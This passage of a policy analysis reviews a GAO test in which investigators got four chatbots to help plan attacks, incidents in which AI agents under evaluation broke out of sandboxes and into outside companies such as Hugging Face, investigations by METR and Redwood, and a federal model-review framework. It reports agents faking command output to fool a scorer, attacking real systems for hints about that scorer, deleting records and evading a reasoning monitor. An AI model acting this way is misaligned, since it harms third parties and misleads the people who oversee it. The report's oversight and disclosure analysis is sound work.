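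| The report did not always distinguish what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators and other sources had added | OpenAI | Pointed to its description of its methods, and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information usable in an attack |
| The companies had improved their models or safeguards since the tests | All four | Acknowledged that the results covered only the versions available at the time |

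The first objection limits how the results can be used but does not undermine the main finding. One success in one trial shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often. If a platform's safeguards fail in its only test, the 95% lower confidence limit on the success rate for such tests is only 5%. Pooling the four tests raises that limit to about 47%, but this assumes that all four platforms were equally easy to break in both scenarios, which is doubtful.

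Google wrote that GAO had tested earlier models and that the company continued to improve its models. It also pointed to its policy against using Gemini for dangerous activities, which is a weak answer to a test concerned with people who intend to break the rules.

SpaceXAI claimed improvements at every layer of its technology. It also objected that GAO had used paid accounts based in the United States, which it treats as lower-risk than free or foreign ones. Grok might therefore have better resisted a tester using a free account. But an attacker can also buy a subscription, so the objection also points to a weakness in how SpaceXAI assigns risk.

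Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content out of an AI system, and wrote that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any one of them can fail. GAO's test showed that at least one investigator could get past those safeguards in spring 2026, but a single test could not show how well they would protect against real attackers over time.

### The missing comparison with a search engine

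Anthropic's complaint about internet searches is the most important of the four for judging the danger. The company made the same argument about Amazon's report in June, except that it pointed to other public models instead of a search engine.

GAO conceded that the details "were not novel" and that many were available on the internet. But it also wrote that plans that could have taken weeks or months took hours with AI, and that the platforms could produce ideas that basic research would not readily turn up.

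GAO did not measure that difference, which it told Anthropic was outside the scope of its audit. The figure of weeks or months is therefore a judgement by its investigators, who had just spent months on the subject. They may well be right, because a chatbot can gather scattered facts, adapt them to a particular city and answer follow-up questions, all of which take time to do by hand. But readers cannot tell whether the saving was twofold or tenfold.

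A controlled comparison would give similar people the same task, let half use a chatbot and half only a search engine, and time both groups. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. GAO could have done this on a small scale, but it would have had to ask more people to plan imaginary attacks, and it would have had a larger amount of dangerous material to keep secure.

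OpenAI's complaint about where the details came from makes the comparison more necessary. MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses but also drew on outside sources and their own experience. An experienced investigator may recognise a mistake and fill a gap that would stop a novice. GAO replied that ChatGPT did supply usable information, which supports its claim that the safeguard failed but does not show how much of each plan came from the chatbot.

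### OpenAI's replay

OpenAI went further than the other companies in testing the objection about outdated models. It reviewed 325 responses and sent the requests that had produced them to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK reports that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. According to FedScoop, OpenAI told GAO that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies and that Astra refused the requests that had produced them.

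If those three came from the 325, fewer than 1% of the responses broke OpenAI's rules. Similarly, Walsh said that one company, which he did not name, had told GAO that of more than 300 prompts, about a third received benign answers, a third received refusals and the rest led to something less harmful. He said this was almost "showing off their safeguards", but that the investigators still got what they were after.

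OpenAI and GAO can both be right because OpenAI judged each response against its policies, while GAO judged the plan that the investigators put together at the end. Many questions that go into planning an attack, such as when an event takes place, are harmless when almost anyone else asks them. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse when the context suggests illicit intent, but they lack that context when investigators conceal their purpose. The 1% figure is therefore a poor measure of how useful the whole conversation was.

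The replay is good evidence that the same requests would get less out of Astra, but weaker evidence that the same investigators would fail, because a person who is refused tries something else. In a replay, the later questions stay the same even if they no longer follow from the new model's answers. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and GAO did not check it independently. A stronger test would give GAO's investigators another 12 hours with the new model.

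Hassan has a different answer to the objection about outdated models. "The older models are still out there," she told New Hampshire Public Radio (*Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities*, 2026). That is a fair reply if a company still offers an old model with its old safeguards. But a company that has withdrawn the model, or added new classifiers in front of it, can reasonably say that the finding no longer describes its product.

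### What the companies can fix

OpenAI needed the requests to replay them, so at least one company had much more detail than the public. It is unclear whether GAO gave them to OpenAI or OpenAI found them in its own records after learning which accounts the investigators had used.

Anthropic apparently had less information. In an October letter, it asked GAO for "any additional detail" that would let it reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. The wording implies that GAO had already shared something. Anthropic thanked GAO's staff for their care with sensitive material but said it could not verify the findings. Without the conversations, it lacked most of what it needed to check them.

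A company with only the public report would not know which scenario its platform had failed. It could test its current model against the general types of technique that GAO lists and would probably find some weaknesses, but it could not tell whether it had fixed the weakness GAO exploited. It also would not know whether the failure came from the model's training, a classifier that missed something, or a monitoring system that reacted too late.

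GAO's reasons for withholding the prompts from the public do not apply to the companies. Each company already runs its own model and can see what it produces, so giving it the transcripts from its own platform would add little risk. The best argument against sharing them is that the company might train its model to refuse those exact prompts and then declare the problem solved. GAO could guard against this by keeping some prompts back for a later test.

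It is unclear when GAO first told the companies what it had found. The investigators ran their tests in the spring, the companies' letters are dated October, and the report became public on November 18. If the companies learned of the weaknesses only when they received a draft in the autumn, their users had spent months with safeguards that the government knew how to bypass. A private researcher who follows coordinated disclosure would report such a flaw at once.

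### What Congress can conclude

GAO made no recommendations. Walsh explained that its reports normally advise federal agencies on how to solve their problems, whereas this one reviewed private companies' products. Hassan, who will become chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in January 2027, has promised that one of its first hearings will cover the risks of AI to homeland security and critical infrastructure. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) quotes her as saying that the committee will also prioritize legislation.

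Her summary of the report goes somewhat beyond its evidence. She said a terrorist could log on to an AI platform and leave in less than 12 hours with "a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. The people who did this were government investigators who also used other sources, and GAO warned that the time depended on the user's experience. The report supports the more modest claim that the safeguards on four popular chatbots did not stop persistent and capable testers in spring 2026.

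That is enough to justify a hearing, and it gives some support to Hassan's proposal that companies tell law enforcement about people who try to manipulate their models in this way. One company noticed the activity and suspended an account, but only after the investigators had finished. A duty to report might encourage companies to look for such attempts sooner. It could also produce many false alarms, because companies would have to distinguish attackers from novelists, researchers and curious users.

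The GAO report gives less support to Hassan's main proposal. She told NHPR that companies should not be able to release a new model until it is clear that their safeguards "would prevent the kind of exploitation" GAO found. No company can yet guarantee that. A law could instead require a model's safeguards to withstand a set amount of skilled effort to bypass them, but GAO's four tests are too few to show what that amount should be or how newer models would perform.

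Her committee could obtain better evidence before it writes the law. It has the power to investigate, so it could ask GAO for the prompts in a closed session. It could then have a technical agency such as CAISI run both scenarios on the current versions of all four platforms, with repeated trials and a comparison group that uses only search engines. The agency could publish the success rates by company without releasing the prompts.

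## Break-ins by AI agents during the labs' own tests

In 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' systems during the labs' own tests. The labs held most of the evidence, unlike in GAO's chatbot tests, where GAO kept the evidence and the companies had to ask for details. In the worst case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins by their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic had deliberately run their tests without some safeguards.

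### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents being tested were supposed to have no internet access. In a technical report of August 26, OpenAI explains that the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software. They then found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

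Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by an autonomous AI agent but did not name the model, because the company did not know which one it was. Its analysts had first tried to study the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The analysts then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers.

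| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call responders | Test agents were using the internal server as a message board and a route into the network |
| July 5 | OpenAI's incident responders | Someone or something had taken administrator control of the server |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face, law enforcement and the public | An AI agent of unknown origin had broken into Hugging Face |
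| July 19 | OpenAI's security staff | Test agents were behaving unexpectedly inside OpenAI's own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably behind the break-in |
| July 21 | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies could then see they were probably investigating the same incident.

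OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the July 5 discovery, OpenAI rebuilt the server, reported the flaw to the software's maker and resumed cyber tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance, although responders had noted it on June 27.

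Press accounts broadly agree with this sequence. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* relays a Reuters story in which two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI recognised its role only after Hugging Face's post. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story had "several inaccuracies" but declined to name them. A month later, OpenAI's own report confirmed the story's main point, that the company linked the attack to its agent a week after the attack had ended.

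### What federal agencies knew

Hugging Face contacted the FBI before learning from OpenAI where the attack had come from, according to a person cited by Reuters. It is less clear what OpenAI told the government. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said the company briefed the Trump administration before its public announcement. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* cites a White House official who confirmed that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed. When The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities, the FBI declined to comment, and neither the Office of the National Cyber Director nor OpenAI replied before publication.

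If these accounts are right, OpenAI probably briefed the administration within about a day of linking its agents to the attack. Most of the delay came earlier, while the company did not understand what its agents were doing. Better monitoring, or a duty to report the server's compromise on July 5, might have shortened that period, but a reporting deadline that runs from when a developer discovers an incident would not have.

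OpenAI's plan for future incidents covers decisions about notifying affected parties "where appropriate" but does not mention governments. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House framework for overseeing powerful models contained no process for public incident reporting when it was shown to companies in early August.

### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) labelled its first account, on July 21, as preliminary. Directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This wording could easily mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI had detected that attack. The alert on July 19 concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems, which the technical report treats as separate from the events that led to the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before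 Hugging Face* (2026) reported in early August that OpenAI had not known of the link until it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials.

On July 28 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. The August report disclosed the missed warnings and showed that agents had read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the secrets included credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

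On September 25 OpenAI announced that a wider review had led it to notify dozens of third parties about potentially harmful or unexpected activity by its models. Governments and universities run some of the websites involved. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites press reports that the departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among those affected. OpenAI generally withholds the names of affected organisations when it thinks they need protection, but the organisations may identify themselves. OpenAI had at first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem, but now attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

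A company that publishes while it is still investigating will have to revise its account, and waiting until September would have been worse for other companies that needed to defend themselves. But anyone who made a decision based on the July post, including the officials OpenAI had briefed, thought the incident was much smaller than it was.

Outsiders can check part of the account without relying on OpenAI. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's forensic timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. Hugging Face recovered them from the agents' logs on an outside service and matched them with its own records. The timeline is good independent evidence of what the agents did to Hugging Face, but it cannot show why they did it or how OpenAI handled its alerts.

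### What METR and Redwood were allowed to see

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted labs to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the motives behind the worst cases and how training had produced them. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

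The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they found gaps in the data. The first set contained only about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In total, the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also questioned nine researchers. To test whether the final set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

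*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had written in July that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, so the outside investigators' access changed the public explanation of the attack. The agents' written reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical.

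Some of the evidence was unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that agents had falsified while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they noticed that its analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agents under review. They checked samples by hand but warned that they had probably missed errors.

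OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigators could not examine whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, how far the security breach extended or how well OpenAI had responded. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in June and early July. The admissions are believable because they embarrass the company, but nobody outside it has confirmed that they are complete.

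OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their access and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. They wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. One marked omission concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. This arrangement is better than silent redaction because readers know roughly where the gaps are. But they still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important, and OpenAI decides whether to invite the investigators again.

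### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on July 23, reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three break-ins by the next day, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on July 27 and the public on July 30. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins, so they might never have learned of them without OpenAI's announcement.

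Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, the models were connected to the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where 15 systems installed it within about an hour, and then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

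In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning that the test setup was more to blame than the models' behaviour. It withdrew that judgement on September 9 because it now thought the models had played down evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

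Anthropic had changed its mind after experiments in which its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In similar experiments, the internal research model usually continued its attack, so its decision to stop in the original incident may have been luck. In July, Anthropic had cited that decision as a reason for cautious optimism. The September summary of the Opus 4.7 incident also states that the model deleted records, which the July post had not mentioned.

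No one could have discovered any of this from the July post alone, because checking Anthropic's explanation required the transcripts and the ability to run the models. Checking Amazon's jailbreak similarly required the prompts and the right version of Fable 5. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can examine one of the four cases closely.

The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's internal search in July missed it. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, and disclosed it about eight months after it happened. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

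Anthropic gave METR broader terms than OpenAI had:

| | OpenAI's terms | Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks at first, with the option to extend |
| Period covered | June 26 to July 13 | Extends beyond the dates of the incidents |
| Employees | The investigators spoke with nine researchers | Anthropic permits employees to share confidential information |

These terms come from Anthropic's description of the agreement, which doesn't establish what METR actually received. Until someone publishes results from the agreement, the public will have learned more from the six days of actual access.

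### Cases from UK AISI, Meta and Google

UK AISI ran the test in which Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The first public account came from this government body rather than a lab. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the institute's report to August 4 and explains that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. By September 9, Anthropic had not yet assessed the transcripts but planned to do so.

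UK AISI is independent of the labs, but it had designed and supervised the test it was reporting on, so it had some of the same reasons as a company to describe the incident favourably. An outside review would be useful in its case too, and Anthropic's planned assessment could provide part of one.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had broken into three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Both disclosures came after OpenAI's, and Axios listed Meta's among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack.

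After any of these break-ins, the affected organisation can check part of the developer's account against its own logs if it still has them. Hugging Face could do this because it caught the attack while the evidence was still recent. An organisation that hears of a break-in months later may have deleted the relevant records, leaving the developer's transcripts as the only evidence.

### What the redacted evidence told METR

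METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, was separate from its investigation of the four incidents. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

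METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples weakened the published conclusion and led METR to think that the company's monitoring was worse than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have withheld these examples for security reasons rather than to hide its failures. Examples of what a monitor misses could help an attacker avoid it, and future models might learn from them too, so even a company acting in good faith would tend to withhold the examples that make its monitoring look bad. One review cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that an outsider can make redaction much less misleading. Without publishing the examples, METR told readers whether the withheld evidence was favorable or unfavorable to the company.

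Anthropic had published one such weakness itself. In its September assessment, the company tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the monitor treated the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as true. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. Anthropic thus described the failure in useful terms without explaining how to repeat it.

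METR's agreement that the risk is low will also become less reassuring as the models improve, because it depends on what they could do in July 2026. If a later risk report reaches the same conclusion, readers will need to know whether the monitoring has improved too, and the monitoring is the part they can see least of.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. As of early December, the case was too recent for a court to have ruled on that claim.

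OpenAI's August report contains evidence for both sides of that question. The company resumed its tests two days after finding the server compromised, and it concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. But it had blocked the known routes before resuming, and the agents then escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote in July that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, though that has little bearing on whether the company was careless.

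Much of the public evidence that OpenAI missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself, so after the suit, a lab's lawyers could reasonably advise it to publish less about future incidents. The Frontier Model Forum had already warned that fear of lawsuits makes information-sharing less useful. The events of 2026 do not yet show whether labs will publish less, because OpenAI's July, August and September disclosures and Anthropic's posts about its four incidents all came before the suit.

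Some evidence suggests that OpenAI had legal risk in mind from the start. Its report mentions that outside lawyers took part in the response and that it hired experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist those lawyers. US law can protect work done for a company's lawyers from disclosure in court, and companies commonly arrange investigations this way after a breach. The prospect of litigation did not stop OpenAI from publishing 38 pages about the incident, though nobody outside the company can tell what it would have published otherwise.

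A lawsuit can also reveal information that a company would rather keep private. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. California could use these powers to ask who decided to continue the test on June 27 and what they knew, questions that METR and Redwood had no permission to investigate. The public might still learn little, since a judge can seal confidential evidence and a settlement could end the case before trial.

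The benefits of disclosure are better documented than the effects of litigation. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to warn organisations that had not known anyone had broken in. A lab that stayed silent to avoid a lawsuit would not lead other labs to give such warnings. Courts and legislators could reduce the incentive to stay silent by treating late or incomplete disclosure more harshly than prompt disclosure, so that a lab is better off publishing an embarrassing report than waiting for somebody else to find the break-in.

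## The federal voluntary review and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves when to tell the government about their agents' break-ins. The Trump administration has two voluntary programmes that could involve officials earlier. One reviews powerful AI models before release, and the other, called Gold Eagle, is a clearinghouse for software flaws. Both come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5.

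### The text of the order

Section 2(d) of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The secretary had to consult the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The clearinghouse coordinates scans for software vulnerabilities so that organisations don't duplicate work. It also confirms that flaws are real and helps distribute patches, starting with the most urgent.

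Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model is a covered frontier model. In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a lab can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" that will get it early.

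The 30 days end on the date the lab plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Press reports often shorten this to "30 days before release," but the public may get the model much later than the partners, or never.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give federal departments, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The department therefore did not contradict the order's wording when it told Anthropic on June 12 that the company needed a licence for Fable 5.

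The order does not mention jailbreaks or safeguards. Its benchmark measures what a model can do, whereas the Fable 5 dispute was about how easily someone could bypass a model's safeguards. Two models with equal hacking ability would presumably receive the same designation even if one had far weaker safeguards.

### How 90 days became 30

Officials first considered stricter versions. An early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The draft that Trump was due to sign in May was voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days with each model. Some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump cancelled the signing ceremony at the last minute, reportedly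 after several technology executives objected. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

The shorter period matters because testers learn a lot from attacking a model again after the lab has fixed it. Thirty days might allow one or two rounds of retesting, fewer than UK AISI had with OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025.

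BGR also found it notable that the signed order added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. The role was minor on paper, and the Commerce Department's real influence over Fable 5 came from export law.

### A model's path through the review

Suppose a lab plans to give a new model to its first trusted partners on March 31, 2027, and wants to take part in the review. The order and press accounts show only part of what would happen.

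| Step | What is known | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| The lab asks whether its model is covered | Asking is voluntary | Which office takes the request and how soon it must answer |
| Officials test the model | They use a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities | The tasks, the threshold and who runs the tests |
| The NSA director decides | The director first consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA | The reasons for any decision |
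| The lab hears the result | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | How much detail the lab receives |
| Officials get access to the model | Access can begin on March 1 | Which agencies take part and what they may use the model for |
| The lab and officials select trusted partners | They do this together | The criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| The lab releases the model | The order requires no clearance | What officials do if they have found a serious flaw |

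The order makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for developing the benchmark. It requires them to consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, but does not name CAISI itself. CAISI has tested more frontier models than any other US civilian agency and may well run some of the tests, but the order does not guarantee it a role.

The phrase "as appropriate" leaves officials free to tell a lab very little. The lab might learn that its model is covered without learning which abilities put it over the threshold or by how much. It would have trouble predicting whether its next model, or a cheaper version of the same one, would be covered too.

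A lab that declines to take part does not violate the order and can release its model on schedule. It might lose goodwill, and perhaps a chance to sell to federal agencies and hospitals, since the order also directs CISA to help them get covered models where appropriate. A participating lab cannot appeal its designation under the order, and under Section 5 the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The lab could stop cooperating, but the NSA director would not have to change the designation.

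The Fable 5 dispute would recur at the last step in the table. If officials found a jailbreak on the twentieth day, nothing published would require them to show the lab their evidence or require the lab to fix the jailbreak before release. Officials and the lab would again have to settle how serious it was, this time in about ten days.

### What the companies agreed to in August

The 60 days ended on August 1. Two days later a White House official said the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already given feedback on a draft. On August 4 White House staff went through the final version with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia.

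Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. A week later, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that no participant had publicly described a final agreement. The reported agreement may therefore mean little more than that no company at the meeting refused the arrangement.

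The framework's contents are known only from unnamed sources, who told Axios that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. The order instead bases coverage on a test of cyber capabilities. The benchmark may be meant to define those two terms, though the sources did not say so.

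Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers would then test nearly the same safeguards that customers would get. But a lab that learns of a weakness this late has less time to fix it and more reason to downplay it.

During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the lab's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict how labs use unreleased models internally. That would be significant because an unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. "Employees" could also mean government employees, since the order calls for protection against insider risks when officials have access to a model.

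Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are outside the framework. Nolan found companies divided over whether this helps them, because they avoid the review but customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese models that worry Washington most, such as those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American review would have had little influence over those companies anyway, and US agencies can test a downloadable model without its developer's help once it is released.

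### The argument over secrecy

The White House told the companies that it would not publish the framework. Officials could have published it, since the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official who had announced that the work was complete came closest to explaining the decision, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). On September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trump to release the document (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished the next day. It appears to be unpublished as of early December.

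Others have made a better case for secrecy than the White House did. Campus Technology points out that publishing detailed tests of offensive hacking could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems. A Semafor columnist argues that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new abilities, which could be valuable for attack and defence and which any government would want to keep private. A lab that knew the threshold could also train a model to score just under it.

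The same columnist nevertheless thinks the secrecy does not inspire confidence, since regulators do not use secret tests for medicines or cars. The Next Web argues that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview create a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. Customers and smaller developers also cannot tell whether officials treat every lab alike. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports an industry worry that companies outside the briefing will not volunteer for a review they know little about.

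The case for secrecy applies mostly to the benchmark's tasks and perhaps its threshold, and hardly at all to the procedure. An attacker would gain nothing from knowing which office receives a request, how many days it has to reply, whether a lab gets written reasons, or what happens when testers find a jailbreak. Officials could also publish how many models they had reviewed and how long each review took. A reviewer with a security clearance could hear a lab's objections without making the test public.

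The secrecy also affects companies unequally. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI saw a draft and could influence it, while companies that were not invited on August 4 didn't know the rules or whether they would be subject to them. Consulting the three labs made sense because their models are the most likely to be covered, but they also compete with the companies that were left out.

### Whether the review is still voluntary

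Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objects more to where the oversight takes place than to the oversight itself. She wants a civilian agency to do the work "where it can be seen and questioned".

The scheme is legally voluntary. The industry helped reduce the review period from 90 days to 30, and no lab is known to have been penalized for declining a review. But Jeffrey Kessler warned Congress that his export control bureau could act against companies that did not follow the process. A lab with a model as capable as Mythos now has to weigh a 30-day review against the risk of losing the product overnight. For most labs, accepting the review is the easy choice, even if the chance of a second shutdown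 is small.

Officials can also ask a company such as OpenAI to limit a release without citing any legal power. The order neither provides for such requests nor forbids them. After June, a company could not rule out consequences for refusing, whatever the official intended.

Officials' role in selecting trusted partners gives the government further influence. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this role could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon. In June, officials used a similar power under export law to choose which partners could return to Mythos 5.

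Joining the review might not protect a lab either. The Fable 5 order followed a report that arrived after release, and 30 days of testing would not rule out another such report. The law firm Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. Labs would have more reason to volunteer if the government promised developers of reviewed models time to respond to later findings, but it has not publicly done so.

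### How Gold Eagle works

The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14, 2026. The Treasury leads it with CISA and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Officials said it would bring a "wartime footing" to repairing software and had already begun taking in vulnerabilities from many industries. The Treasury's remarks put the early emphasis on banks, according to a law firm's analysis in the National Law Review.

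Reports need sorting because there are so many of them. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. If several organisations use such models to check the same software, they will report many of the same bugs to the same few maintainers.

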